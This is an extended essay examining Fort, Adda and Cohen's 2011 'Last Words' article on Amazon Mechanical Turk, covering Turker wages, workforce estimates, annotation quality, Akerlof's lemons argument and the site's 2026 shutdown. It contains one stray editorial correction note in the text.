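# "Amazon Mechanical Turk: Gold Mine or Coal Mine?" by Karën Fort, Gilles Adda and K. Bretonnel Cohen (2011)

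## What is the article, and what was it responding to?

*Amazon Mechanical Turk: Gold Mine or Coal Mine?* is an eight-page opinion article by Karën Fort, Gilles Adda and K. Bretonnel Cohen, published in June 2011 in *Computational Linguistics*, the journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It is about Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had come to buy data there regularly. NLP is the field that builds and studies software for human language. Amazon opened the site in November 2005 and closed it on 30 September 2026, a date Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*.

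Fort and colleagues argue that MTurk is an unregulated labour market where workers earn less than two dollars an hour on average and have no guarantee of payment. They accept that MTurk data are good enough for some purposes, but point to harder tasks on which untrained workers did badly. They also predict that if researchers keep boasting about how little they paid, funding agencies will come to expect that price, and nobody will be able to pay for slower methods. They ask colleagues to look for alternatives and to press funders for ethical review and fair labour practices.

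The article ran in the "Last Words" column of *Computational Linguistics*. On the column's page, the journal's editors describe such pieces as offering "a personal opinion or provocative perspective". So the article reports no experiment and instead draws on a count of papers, other people's surveys, arithmetic on those surveys, and results from the NLP literature.

All three authors knew the traditional work of labelling language data by hand, which MTurk was undercutting. Fort worked near Nancy at INIST, the documentation institute of the French national research centre (CNRS), and was writing a doctorate on how to organise manual text annotation. Adda was a research engineer at LIMSI, a CNRS laboratory in Orsay. In a prize profile, the CNRS (2010) credits him with work on speech recognition and with building collections of language data since a time when they were rare. Cohen worked on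 computational pharmacology at the University of Colorado School of Medicine. Fort and Adda also had a stake in that traditional work, since their institutions ran annotation projects of this kind.

### One task, from posting to payment

Amazon took the name Mechanical Turk from an eighteenth-century hoax, a chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. On the site, Requesters posted tasks and set the price, and Turkers did them for pay. Each task was called a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT.

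The article's example of a job that computers could not then do is translating English into Urdu. The Requester splits the text into sentences and offers each one as a HIT, for a reward that Fort and colleagues put at US$0.05. Setting up HITs was simple. In a 2009 post on the blog Language Log, *In defense of Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, the linguist Christopher Potts described writing one page of instructions with a blank in it and uploading a file with one item per line, from which the site generated a HIT for every line. The Requester paid the whole sum in advance, plus a surcharge for Amazon.

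The Requester also chose how many different Turkers should do each HIT, so that an answer could be chosen by vote. Amazon's default filters let Requesters select Turkers by country and by the share of their past work that Requesters had approved. Callison-Burch and Dredze (2010) noted in *Creating Speech and Language Data With Amazon's Mechanical Turk* that there was no ready-made filter for language skills. A Requester who wanted people able to read Urdu had to write a test.

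A Turker then picked the HIT from a long list, typed a translation within the time limit and submitted it. At five cents a sentence, a Turker had to finish 40 sentences in an hour to earn two dollars, or one every 90 seconds, with no time lost searching for the next batch.

Amazon passed on the five cents only if the Requester accepted the translation. If the Requester rejected it, the Turker got nothing and, as Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) explained in *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork*, the Requester still kept the translation. The rejection also lowered the Turker's approval rate, which other Requesters used as a filter, so it could exclude the Turker from better-paid work later. The site did not show Turkers how often a given Requester rejected work. Callison-Burch and Dredze, who were enthusiastic users, conceded in a footnote that an unscrupulous Requester could reject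 everything and still download it.

Fort and colleagues classify Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) as microwork, meaning work divided into small pieces and paid for by the piece. They distinguish microwork from crowdsourcing, the broader practice of giving a job to many people over the web, whether or not they are paid. The distinction matters to their argument because crowdsourcing also covers the game with a purpose, an online game whose players produce useful data as they play. One such game, *Phrase Detectives*, gave Amazon vouchers only to its best contributors, and the French word game *JeuxDeMots* gave no prizes. They thought that calling MTurk a game of this kind hid the fact that people came for the money.

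### Why researchers wanted cheap labels

Much NLP software learns from examples that people have labelled. For example, a researcher building a program to tell which meaning of "president" a sentence uses needs many sentences with the meaning already marked, some to train the program and others to test it. Adding such labels to text or speech is called annotation. The labelled collection is a language resource, a term that also covers other material for building or testing language software, such as people's judgments of a program's output.

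Good annotation was slow and expensive. Fort (2012) gave figures in *Les ressources annotées, un enjeu pour l'analyse de contenu*, the slides of a doctoral defence. For the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with its grammar marked, annotators trained for two months to reach 475 words an hour on sentence structure. At that speed, annotating its three million words would take more than 6,300 hours. The Prague Dependency Treebank, a similar resource with 1.8 million words and punctuation marks, took 22 people five years and cost $600,000, or about 33 cents per word or punctuation mark. Few groups could afford to build such a resource, but the whole field relied on the existing ones. Callison-Burch and Dredze found that the Penn Treebank paper was the most cited in the ACL's network of papers.

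In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) took five labelling tasks that already had expert answers and had ten Turkers label each item again. They collected 21,690 labels for $25.82.

The most detailed comparison concerned emotion. Turkers read 100 news headlines and scored each for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and for how positive or negative it was overall. A single Turker agreed with the experts less than another expert did, but averaging several Turkers' scores removed much of the individual error. Across all the scales, it took an average of four Turkers to match one expert. Two were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but ten were not enough for fear. When Turkers chose among three possible meanings of the word "president", their majority vote differed from the expert answer in one of 177 cases, and the expert answer turned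 out to be wrong in that case.

Snow and colleagues had picked tasks they expected untrained people to learn easily, and every answer was a number or a choice from a short list. Their result was therefore strong evidence about easy tasks but rather weak evidence about hard ones. The study provided no evidence about hourly pay. Its table gives 143.9 hours for the five tasks together, but this is the time from posting the HITs to receiving the last answer. Callison-Burch and Dredze later cited the figure as more than 140 hours of human effort, which would make the pay about 18 cents an hour, but the table does not support that reading.

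Potts made the case as a linguist with a small question, whether putting "totally" in front of a word like "superb" or "horrible" makes it more extreme. Potts posted 43 words and phrases, asked for 50 ratings of each at one cent a rating, and had all 2,150 ratings in about five hours for $32.25, a third of which went to Amazon. The ratings showed that "totally" does have this effect, as expected. Potts argued that the experiment filled a small gap that would have been difficult or costly to fill in a university laboratory.

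The ethics came up in the comments below the post. A reader asked what Potts's institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people at an American university, had said. Potts had not yet faced that question because he had paid out of pocket, but he expected the board to ask whether the wages were fair. Another commenter replied that many Turkers did not really see the tasks as employment and placed them somewhere between giving blood and solving a newspaper crossword. The article sets out to refute this belief, which is common among users of the site.

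By 2010 the practice had its own workshop, *Creating Speech and Language Data with Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, held on 6 June in Los Angeles at the annual meeting of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL). Amazon funded its central exercise. According to the proceedings, 35 teams each received $100 of credit to spend on any annotation task they liked. They had ten days to run their experiments and had to publish the data. The programme included 24 of the resulting papers. Most of those teams did not spend much more than their $100, so the organisers, Callison-Burch and Dredze, estimated the total cost at about $2,400.

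That sum paid for, among other things, photographs of handwritten shopping lists in Arabic and Spanish, word lists for dozens of languages, and 332 Arabic nicknames. One team paid Turkers ten cents a sentence to retranslate a standard Urdu test set of 1,792 sentences, and the cheap version could still be used to rank translation programs. The organisers thought that prices like these would let researchers try odd ideas that nobody would have risked at the old cost, and it seems to me that the shopping lists bear this out.

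[Correction to the sentence above: it should end at "at the old cost"; the clause after that is a drafting error and should be deleted.]

Callison-Burch and Dredze also responded to the suspicion that MTurk was a "digital sweatshop" exploiting workers in poor countries, using a survey of 1,000 Turkers in which 47% of respondents lived in the United States and 34% in India. These figures show where Turkers lived, but not what they earned or whether they had better options.

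Fort and colleagues give the best-known figure for the saving, writing that MTurk cut the cost of language resources to a tenth or less of the usual price. They cite an overview by Callison-Burch and Dredze, which describes substantially reduced costs but gives no such ratio. A saving of that size is plausible for simple labels, though the citation does not establish it.

### How far the habit had spread

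To show that this was more than a fringe practice, Fort and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the association's online paper archive, for the phrase "Mechanical Turk" on 5 November 2010. They read the 124 hits and found 86 papers whose authors had used the site. The hits included 35 papers from the Los Angeles workshop (34 contributions and the overview). If all 35 are among the 86, a single workshop that Amazon had subsidised accounts for about two fifths of the total. That still leaves about 50 papers from elsewhere, which is a lot for a five-year-old service.

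The true number was probably higher. Fort, Adda and Cohen knew that their search had missed a 2008 paper by Biadsy, Hirschberg and Filatova, whose published text never mentions MTurk, although the conference presentation made clear that the researchers had used it. One missed paper isn't enough to estimate how many others the search missed. *Computational Linguistics* itself had published no paper that used MTurk before the issue that carried the article, which also included one.

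### Critics before 2011

Adda had already raised the article's main objections three weeks before the workshop. On 17 May 2010, he and Mariani, a LIMSI colleague, gave a talk in Malta on the ethics and law of using MTurk. In their slides, *Language resources & Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Adda and Mariani, 2010), they object to pay below two dollars an hour, the lack of job security, and the uncertainty over whether Turkers are legally contractors or employees. They suspect that a small, very active group who rely on the income do most of the work. They also argue that cheap production leads funders to give less money for language resources, which leaves researchers no choice except something like MTurk. The slides include two of the article's remedies, a minimum wage and a review modelled on the IRB.

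That July, in the post *Work and the Internet*, the computer scientist Luis von Ahn (2010) raised the question of minimum wages. Von Ahn had helped to found the study of "human computation", which combines people and machines to solve problems that neither can solve alone, so he was not hostile to the idea behind MTurk. But some tasks on the site paid about $0.30 an hour, when the minimum wage in Guatemala was about $1. He had also heard more than one company say that it used MTurk because it would otherwise have to pay people $7 an hour. Von Ahn asked whether governments should regulate such sites but left the question open, partly because it was unclear which country's minimum wage should apply.

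Silberman and colleagues had interviewed Turkers and read their forums. They reported complaints about unexplained rejections, faulty tasks that damaged a Turker's record, and Amazon's limited response to messages. In 2008 they had built Turkopticon, a browser add-on that let Turkers rate Requesters, and by 2010 it held over 7,000 reviews. They did not want MTurk to close. They thought that a bargain can leave both parties better off and still have bad terms, and that the site's designers had chosen many of those terms.

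Compared with this earlier work, the article is less original on wages than its later reputation might suggest. It did bring the complaint to NLP researchers, in the ACL's own journal, and counted how many of them were involved. It also estimated how few people did most of the work, and explained in economic terms how low pay might drive good workers away. Adda and Mariani's slides had granted that combining several Turkers' answers gives the quality of a human expert. A year later, Adda and the two new co-authors disputed that for difficult tasks, so the objection was now about the science as well as fairness.

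## Were Turkers workers, and how badly were they paid?

Fort and colleagues argue that a small group does most of the tasks on MTurk, and that many of its members need the money. They call it a fiction that MTurk is a human version of grid computing, in which thousands of idle machines each contribute a little processing time to one large calculation. Many researchers held this view, assuming that a vast crowd was giving up a few spare minutes, so nobody was really working and the pay hardly mattered. Fort and colleagues conclude that MTurk is a labour market for the people who need the money, and that paying them under two dollars an hour without protection is unacceptable.

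### How many people did the work?

More than 500,000 people had registered as Turkers, but Amazon published little about how many of them did any tasks (HITs). Fort and colleagues estimated that number from how many HITs all Turkers did in a week and how many each Turker did.

For individual activity they turned to a survey from February 2010, which Ipeirotis described in *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010). The 1,000 respondents gave their weekly activity as a range, so their answers added up to somewhere between 138,654 and 395,106 HITs. For the weekly total they used the Mechanical Turk Tracker, a program with which Ipeirotis recorded the HITs on the site every hour. It showed 700,000 HITs a week. That was too few, because the tracker missed HITs that Turkers finished within the hour, and it counted a HIT once even if several people did it. According to Fort and colleagues, Ipeirotis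 suggested a correction in the comments under a blog post, *The New Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010). They should multiply by 1.7 for the missed HITs and by 5 for the repeated ones:

700,000 × 1.7 × 5 = 5,950,000 HITs a week

Fort and colleagues calculated that 5.95 million HITs would take 15,059 Turkers if every 1,000 Turkers did 395,106 HITs, or 42,912 if every 1,000 did only 138,654. They then used a finding from a 2009 blog post, that the busiest fifth of Turkers do 80% of the HITs, to estimate a core of 3,011 to 8,582 people.

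The factor of 1.7 is doubtful. According to the printed footnote, the tracker misses "∼70 of the posted HITs", with no percent sign. If it missed 70% of all HITs, it recorded only 30%, and the multiplier should be 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. That would raise the weekly total to 11.7 million HITs, the number of Turkers to between 29,500 and 84,100, and the core to between 5,900 and 16,800. A factor of 1.7 is correct only if the missed HITs equalled 70% of those it recorded. The footnote's wording fits the larger multiplier better, but Fort and colleagues attribute the 1.7 to Ipeirotis, who knew the tracker best.

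The survey probably pushed the estimate down too. It was open for three weeks, and people who used the site daily were more likely to see it than people who visited once a month. Respondents averaged between 139 and 395 HITs a week, although Ipeirotis found that most Turkers did 20 to 100, so a few very busy people pulled the average up. Fort and colleagues thought the bias was minor, partly because several surveys agreed, but surveys that recruit people in the same way can share a bias.

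Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, estimated the number of Turkers with a method ecologists use to count animals. They posted a five-cent survey every 15 minutes for 28 months from March 2015, and 39,461 people answered. The survey drew 2,812 people in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, 593 of whom had also answered in April. If every Turker was equally likely to answer, the April group made up about 21% of all Turkers, which puts the total at 13,410. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, had used a similar method to reach their even lower figure.

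But some Turkers were more likely to answer than others. The busiest appeared in both months, which increased the overlap and made the population look smaller than it was. When Difallah and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated that about 178,800 people had used the site over the 28 months, and that 78% of them had never answered the survey. A more cautious method gave a minimum of about 97,600. Only about 2,450 people were available at any one time, and half of all Turkers left within about 400 days.

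The number of Turkers depends heavily on the period over which they are counted, so none of this directly refutes the 2011 estimate, which concerns people active in a typical week. Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, found 43,274 people in the United States who had done at least one HIT in two months of 2019. The article's range was therefore believable, though its lower end was probably too low.

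The argument about labour depends less on this total than on how unevenly Turkers shared the work, and later evidence supports Fort and colleagues' view that they shared it unevenly. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2018) recorded a mean of 1,302 HITs per Turker but a median of only 128.5, and one person did 107,432. The ethical question is whether the core group of active Turkers needed the money, regardless of whether there were 3,000 or 17,000 of them.

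### Work or pastime?

Ipeirotis asked Turkers why they did HITs and let them choose as many of six reasons as they liked. From this survey and a similar one by Ross and colleagues, Fort and colleagues report that 60% of Turkers found MTurk a fruitful way to spend free time and get some cash. About 50% used it as a secondary source of income and 20% as a primary one. Killing time was a reason for 20% of Turkers, but for only 5% of Indian Turkers. Fort and colleagues conclude that money matters to most Turkers and leisure to only 30%.

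That 30% appears to come from subtracting the 20% and the 50% from 100%. The subtraction doesn't work, because one person could tick both kinds of income as well as free time. Ipeirotis described "secondary" income as pocket change for hobbies, gadgets and going out, which sounds much less like a second job than the article's phrase does. "Primary" purposes meant things like petrol, bills and groceries. Someone with a full-time job who bought groceries with MTurk money could tick that box, so the 20% are people who spent the money on necessities, not all of whom lived on it.

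Fort and colleagues first conclude that the surveys show MTurk is labour for the 20%, who by their calculation perform more than a third of all HITs. They acknowledge that the surveys do not show this for everyone. A page later, however, they write that a *majority* of Turkers treat the site as a source of income and not as a hobby. The survey evidence supports the claim about the 20% much better than the claim about the majority.

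Later surveys found that a minority of similar size relied on MTurk for income. In Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (2016), 25% of American respondents got all or most of their income from MTurk, and 53% got very little. Of those who relied on the site, 61% lived in households with less than $40,000 a year.

The main contrary evidence comes from Moss and colleagues, who surveyed 2,026 American Turkers in December 2019. In their sample, 55.8% called MTurk paid leisure, 36.7% part-time work and 7.5% full-time work. About 69% spent the money on non-essentials and 19.9% on essentials, almost the same share as in 2010. Respondents described their finances much as other Americans did. On average, they said they would give up MTurk only for a job paying about $26 an hour.

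Moss and colleagues disclose that they all worked for CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run studies on MTurk. Their sampling was still better than that of earlier surveys. They drew people at random from four levels of experience so that the busiest Turkers would not dominate the sample. However, the main results count each person equally, and 35% of the population had ever done fewer than 100 HITs. This is the right way to describe Turkers as a population, but it underrepresents the people who do most of the work. The more HITs people had done, the less likely they were to call MTurk leisure, though even among the most experienced no more than a fifth called it full-time work.

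People's motives are a weak test of whether something is labour. A student who waits tables to pay for concert tickets is working, and the restaurant owes that student the same wage it owes a parent with rent to pay. So the finding about paid leisure weakens the claim that the typical Turker was in need, but it does not show that MTurk was not work.

Members of the forum Turker Nation had little patience with the idea that they worked for fun. For *Being A Turker*, Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues spent more than 200 hours reading the forum's public threads. One member wrote that a worker who did not care about pay would be a "requesters dream come true". Yearly earnings ranged from about $50 to about $15,000, and the higher figure was roughly what a full-time job at the federal minimum wage paid. One poster worked on MTurk in the evenings and during slow periods at a day job, after the employer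 had cut wages. Forum members probably take the work more seriously than most Turkers, and Martin and colleagues limit their claims to that forum.

### What an hour paid

Fort and colleagues rely on a 2009 survey by Ross and colleagues that put mean pay at $1.25 an hour. The best later evidence comes from Hara and colleagues, who used a browser add-on to time 3.8 million HITs as 2,676 Turkers did them between September 2014 and January 2017. The median Turker earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 4% earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. So "under two dollars" was still true of the typical Turker several years later, though not of the mean.

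Turkers' working time is hard to measure because they often accept several HITs at once to reserve them. Hara and colleagues divided each Turker's rewards by the time between accepting a HIT and submitting or returning it, which counts the waiting time as work. The median rose to $2.11 an hour when they merged overlapping HITs, and was $1.99 when they also counted gaps of up to a minute between tasks, so the choice of method makes little difference.

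Unfinished tasks matter more, because HITs that Turkers began and handed back unpaid took up 45,778 of the 143,981 recorded hours, or about 32%. The logs don't record why Turkers returned them, and the reasons could range from a broken web page to boredom. Half of these tasks lasted under 29 seconds, but the average was over six minutes, so some Turkers may have left the screen. Excluding all of those hours would raise total earnings per hour by about 47%, but the typical Turker would still earn far less than the minimum wage.

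The logs cover Turkers who chose to install the add-on. Half of them had about six hours of recorded work or less, so newcomers strongly influence the median. Other methods gave higher figures but also have limitations. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% of respondents put their pay below $5 an hour and 8% put it at $8 or more. Amazon showed Turkers what they had earned but not how long they had worked, so they had to guess their hours.

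Moss and colleagues calculated mean pay of $5.48 an hour for late 2015 and $6.85 for the end of 2019, from 26 million completed assignments. They counted only the time from the start to the end of each completed task, which leaves out time spent searching for work or on abandoned tasks. Their data came from studies that researchers ran through CloudResearch, which paid better than much other work. In the logs of Hara and colleagues, the median survey HIT paid $4.88 an hour. A group made up largely of transcription, translation and tagging paid $1.26, and tasks such as rating articles and categorising images paid $8.94. NLP researchers bought work of all these kinds, so a single average for the site is a poor guide to what they paid.

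Requesters could also choose to pay more. Counting each Requester once, Hara and colleagues found an average payment of $11.58 an hour. They traced the low wages partly to a small number of Requesters who posted huge batches of low-paid tasks, one of whom accounted for 405,709 of the logged HITs. Fort and colleagues blame low prices on Requesters' difficulty in telling good workers from cheats, which also affects the quality of the data.

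But raising the price of a HIT may not raise hourly pay. In *Ethical Issues in Corpus Linguistics and Annotation* (2016), Cohen, Fort and colleagues varied the payment for language tasks on MTurk and found that Turkers spent longer on the better-paid ones, so the hourly rate stayed about the same. Across the whole site, Hara and colleagues found that higher-priced HITs did pay more per hour. They estimated about $2.06 an hour for a one-cent HIT and about $8.84 for a one-dollar HIT. Both results can be true, because Cohen and colleagues changed the price of similar work, whereas a one-dollar HIT is usually a different task from a one-cent HIT. A Requester who wants to pay fairly therefore has to check how long people take.

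Whether two dollars an hour is unacceptable also depends on where the worker lives. More than 55% of the Indian respondents to the 2010 survey had household incomes below $10,000 a year. Ipeirotis thought that the few Turkers who made over $1,000 a month would find that income satisfactory if they lived in India. At $1.77 an hour, though, earning $1,000 in a month would take 565 hours, or about 19 hours a day. The argument from low living costs also became weaker as the workforce changed. In 2015–2017, about 75% of respondents to a survey by Difallah and colleagues were American.

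### Fair dealing and free choice

In *The Condition of the Turking Class* (2010), the economist John Horton tested the charge of exploitation. He asked some Turkers what percentage of employers in their home country treated workers honestly and fairly, and asked others the same about Requesters. The 192 usable answers averaged about 64% for ordinary employers and 69% for Requesters, a difference too small to be statistically significant. But 44% of those who judged Requesters thought that more than 80% of them were fair, compared with 22% of those who judged ordinary employers. Horton concluded that talk of rampant exploitation was mistaken.

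The respondents were still on the site, and those with the worst experiences may have left. They were also giving their opinion of Requesters to a Requester. Horton acknowledges both problems, and adds that a worker's sense of fairness does not measure fairness itself. The question also covered only how Requesters behave, not whether the pay or the rules are fair. A Turker can believe that most Requesters deal honestly and still think the work is underpaid. In the survey by Moss and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they were underpaid, compared with the 40% to 50% of Americans who usually say so about their jobs.

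Critics reply that people who need money have little real choice. Williamson, in *On the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2016), describes interviews with Turkers who worked long hours for very low wages and relied on the income for basic needs. Krystal Kauffman came to MTurk in 2015, after an illness meant she had to work from home. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), she rejects the idea that people like her freely accepted low pay, and writes that she had "no meaningful choice". Her case is good evidence that a wage isn't fair just because someone accepts it. But the critics' reply supports better pay and better rules much more than a boycott, because people with few options are worse off if they lose one.

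### Rights on paper and in practice

Fort and colleagues say that Turkers had no guarantee of payment, no right to bargain collectively and no access to lawsuits or government agencies. The first claim matches Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, in the version on the site in 2026. A Requester may reject work only for good cause, but Amazon takes no responsibility for disputes, so the agreement doesn't provide anyone to decide whether the cause was good. Requesters can keep the work they reject because they own it as soon as the Turker does the task.

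Rejection was rare, at least among people who used the add-on. Requesters rejected 0.6% of the HITs whose outcome Hara and colleagues could see, and these took up 0.7% of the working time. But outcomes were available for only 29.6% of the HITs, and Turkers may have returned risky tasks to protect their approval rates. Without a guarantee of payment, they probably lost less from rejections than from avoiding such tasks.

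The contract also makes Turkers independent contractors, with no sick leave and no compensation for injury, so no minimum wage law protects them, as Turkopticon's *Fair payment* explains. Some institutions doubted that this status would hold. One university's legal department refused to let researchers spend grant money on MTurk because it feared that long-serving Turkers might claim to be employees and demand health benefits. Fort and colleagues report this case, but it is somewhat at odds with their statement that Turkers had no legal recourse.

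Christopher Otey soon tested the point with a class action against CrowdFlower, a company that sold crowd labour. *Readings* (2013), an online list of material on the ethics of crowd work, links to the June 2013 complaint in the federal court in San Francisco. The two sides settled, so the court never ruled on whether such workers were employees. Workers could therefore go to court, but doing so was uncertain and expensive for people who earned a few dollars a day.

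Turkers also organised through Turkopticon, the add-on for rating Requesters, which grew into an advocacy group run by workers. According to Kauffman, who became one of its organisers in 2020, the group met Amazon's MTurk staff to pass on complaints and propose solutions. Amazon had no duty to negotiate with them.

From 16 May 2024, Amazon locked some American Turkers out of their accounts, apparently because of a fault in its payment system. By early September, 305 people had reported suspensions to Turkopticon, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* (2024). Turkopticon could confirm that 146 of them had their accounts back. Amazon said that the problem had affected relatively few workers and that it had restored every account. One 68-year-old man, whose main income came from MTurk, could not buy food or pay his rent during the suspension.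 Amazon's support staff told some people to open new accounts, which its own rules forbade, and the company then banned two who did.

An employer can make payroll mistakes too, but these workers had no manager to call and no clear way to recover lost earnings. During an earlier round of suspensions, in January 2024, organisers spent two weeks going back and forth with Amazon. When the affected workers met, they identified the task that had caused the suspensions within half an hour.

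Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026. News that the site would shut down broke on 25 August, about five weeks before it did. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of users saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she met heard about it from one another. Amazon emailed users two days after the news broke. It gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services.

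Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, started on MTurk in 2008 while on maternity leave. She went full time in 2012, after losing a job, so that she could care for her son. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), she said that some people still worked there nearly full time and were worried. Schlosser (2026), in *‘Losing a piece of my life’*, described both nostalgia and anxiety on workers' forums. Some of the site's most persistent critics, who had asked Amazon for years to change the terms of the work, also regretted the loss of income. Amazon alone set both those terms and the terms on which the work ended.

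## Did low pay produce poor data?

Fort and colleagues accept that Turkers' transcriptions and translations are good enough to train and test software that does the same jobs. They doubt the quality of Turkers' work on harder tasks, citing four studies from 2010. They also make an economic argument that low pay leads to poor quality by driving good workers off the site. The four studies can't settle whether this happens, since only one compared rates of pay, and only in passing.

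### Four tasks that went badly

Bhardwaj, Passonneau and colleagues (2010), in *Anveshan*, asked people which dictionary sense of "long", "fair" or "quiet" a sentence used. Five or six trained annotators labelled 100 sentences for each word, and fourteen or fifteen Turkers labelled the same sentences and 50 more. The scores below measure how much the members of each group agreed with each other, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

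| Word | Senses to choose from | Trained annotators | Turkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 9 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| fair | 10 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| quiet | 6 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Fort and colleagues contrast this with the near-perfect result of Snow and colleagues on "president", and point out that those Turkers had three senses to choose from, compared with an average of 9.5 here. But 9.5 is the average for all ten words that the trained annotators labelled, and the average for the three words that Turkers saw is 8.3. The number of senses can't be the whole explanation, because "quiet" had the fewest senses and the worst agreement.

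Poor agreement is a warning sign, but it does not prove that the combined labels are wrong. Passonneau returned to the problem with Carpenter in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), which argues that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good data. They applied a statistical model to crowdsourced word-sense labels. Such models estimate each annotator's reliability and weight the answers accordingly, so a few careful annotators can outweigh many careless ones.

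Weighting does not help when most people make the same mistake, which is roughly what happened in Gillick and Liu's *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (2010). They paid Turkers seven cents a time to score news summaries that eight computer systems had produced and experts had already scored. One system was a crude baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, up to 100 words. The Turkers ranked it first for overall quality, though the experts had ranked it sixth. Its summaries read smoothly because journalists had written the sentences, and the Turkers seem to have confused readability with content.

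Without the baseline, the two rankings are quite similar. Both groups ranked the same three systems highest, in the same order, and the only real change is that one system dropped from fourth to sixth. But two Turkers who scored the same summary differed by an average of 2.4 points on a ten-point scale, so the order of the remaining systems may be partly due to luck. Gillick and Liu doubted that more judgments would fix the problem, and recommended redesigning the task to test content separately.

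For the third case, Fort and colleagues quote complaints from Tratz and Hovy, who asked Turkers to name the relation between the two nouns in a compound. The site gave them no practical way to make each Turker label every item. They asked for native English speakers but could not check, and the quality of the work varied considerably. Fort and colleagues leave out the results. Tratz and Hovy collected ten answers for each of 150 compounds and gave more weight to Turkers who often agreed with others. With 43 relations to choose from, the combined answers matched the researchers' own labels 59% of the time, compared with 51% for their software. Tratz and Hovy considered this good agreement for such a difficult task.

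In the fourth case, the business-review site Yelp paid Turkers to check corrections that users had suggested to its listings. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that sorts texts by the words in them, was better than the Turkers at deciding whether a business was, for example, a restaurant or a shop. According to *Towards Building a High-Quality Workforce with Mechanical Turk* (Paul W., 2011), Yelp had trained the program on over 12 million reviews and added some rules to correct common errors. Few researchers had that much data. Yelp still thought people were suitable for other tasks, such as checking phone numbers.

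Paul W., who worked on the project, writes that only 35.6% of the workers passed Yelp's basic multiple-choice test. KDnuggets' *AI Defeats the Hivemind* (2011) gives a far lower pass rate, 79 people out of 4,660, but Paul W. is the better source because of his direct involvement. He also writes that many of the workers earned between $6 and $9 an hour, several times the two dollars that Fort and colleagues object to. This figure is rough because he distrusted the site's time records. If it is close, the task paid unusually well, and low pay is a poor explanation for why Turkers did worse on it than a simple program.

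### The market for lemons

The economic argument comes from a 1970 paper on used cars by George Akerlof. A buyer who can't tell a sound car from a bad one (a "lemon") will only offer a price that suits the average car. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars withdraw.

Fort and colleagues compare Requesters to the buyers. Requesters cannot tell careful Turkers from cheats who answer at random or use robots, so they offer everyone very low pay. Careful Turkers leave because they cannot earn enough, which lowers the quality of the work. Fort and colleagues add that the number of Turkers stays steady because naive newcomers replace those who leave.

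Ipeirotis had already applied Akerlof's idea to MTurk. Giberson summarised Ipeirotis's version in *An Example of Ways Poorly Constructed Markets Can Fail* in January 2011, five months before the article by Fort and colleagues appeared. Fort and colleagues refer readers to Ipeirotis for the weakness of the site's reputation system, but they credit only Akerlof for the comparison with lemons.

The site had a reputation system of sorts, the approval rate. Requesters could learn little from it because most of them approved nearly everything. Yelp rarely rejected work, even though it found many spammers. Gillick and Liu admitted only Turkers with an approval rate of at least 96%, and still rejected nearly 30% of the work because the Turkers had finished in under 25 seconds.

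*Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?* (Ipeirotis, November 2011) illustrates the argument with invented wages. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the Requester takes a majority vote. If workers make their mistakes independently, it takes 13 who are each right 80% of the time to match one who is right 99% of the time. At $1 an hour each, the 13 cost $13 an hour. A Requester who has learned which workers are excellent can hire one for $4, four times the going rate, and save about 70%. A new Requester who offers everyone $4 attracts both kinds of worker and cannot tell them apart, so still needs 13 answers and pays $52.

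One important difference from the article's version is that the good workers can stay on MTurk. Some of them stay with Requesters who know them, and earn more than the crowd but much less than their work is worth. Newcomers, including most academics with a single small project, get the remaining workers. The example probably exaggerates how well voting works on difficult tasks, since Gillick and Liu's Turkers did not make their mistakes independently.

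Fort and colleagues also report that, according to many articles, paying more does not improve quality. Low pay could still lead to bad work over a longer period. When one Requester raises the price of one batch, the same people are on the site that day, and the extra money attracts cheats as well as careful workers. Gillick and Liu had to reject more work at ten cents a HIT than at seven, and suspected that the lower rate put off people who only wanted the money. But if every Requester pays badly for years, people with better options may stop coming, and raising the price of a single batch can't reverse that.

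Fort and colleagues' argument depends on the best workers having left sooner than the others, but they offer no evidence that this happened. Difallah and colleagues later measured high turnover, but their figures do not distinguish good workers from bad ones.

### Requesters' power over pay

Fort and colleagues reject the most obvious explanation for low pay, that too many people were competing for the work. They say there were too few Turkers, citing Requesters' trouble finding speakers of particular languages and getting very large batches done. But this shortage may only show that five cents was too little to attract enough workers.

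Research on employers' power over wages supports a different explanation. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly Turkers responded to changes in pay. They found an elasticity of about 0.1, so a Requester who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the workers. In a competitive market, most of the workers would go elsewhere.

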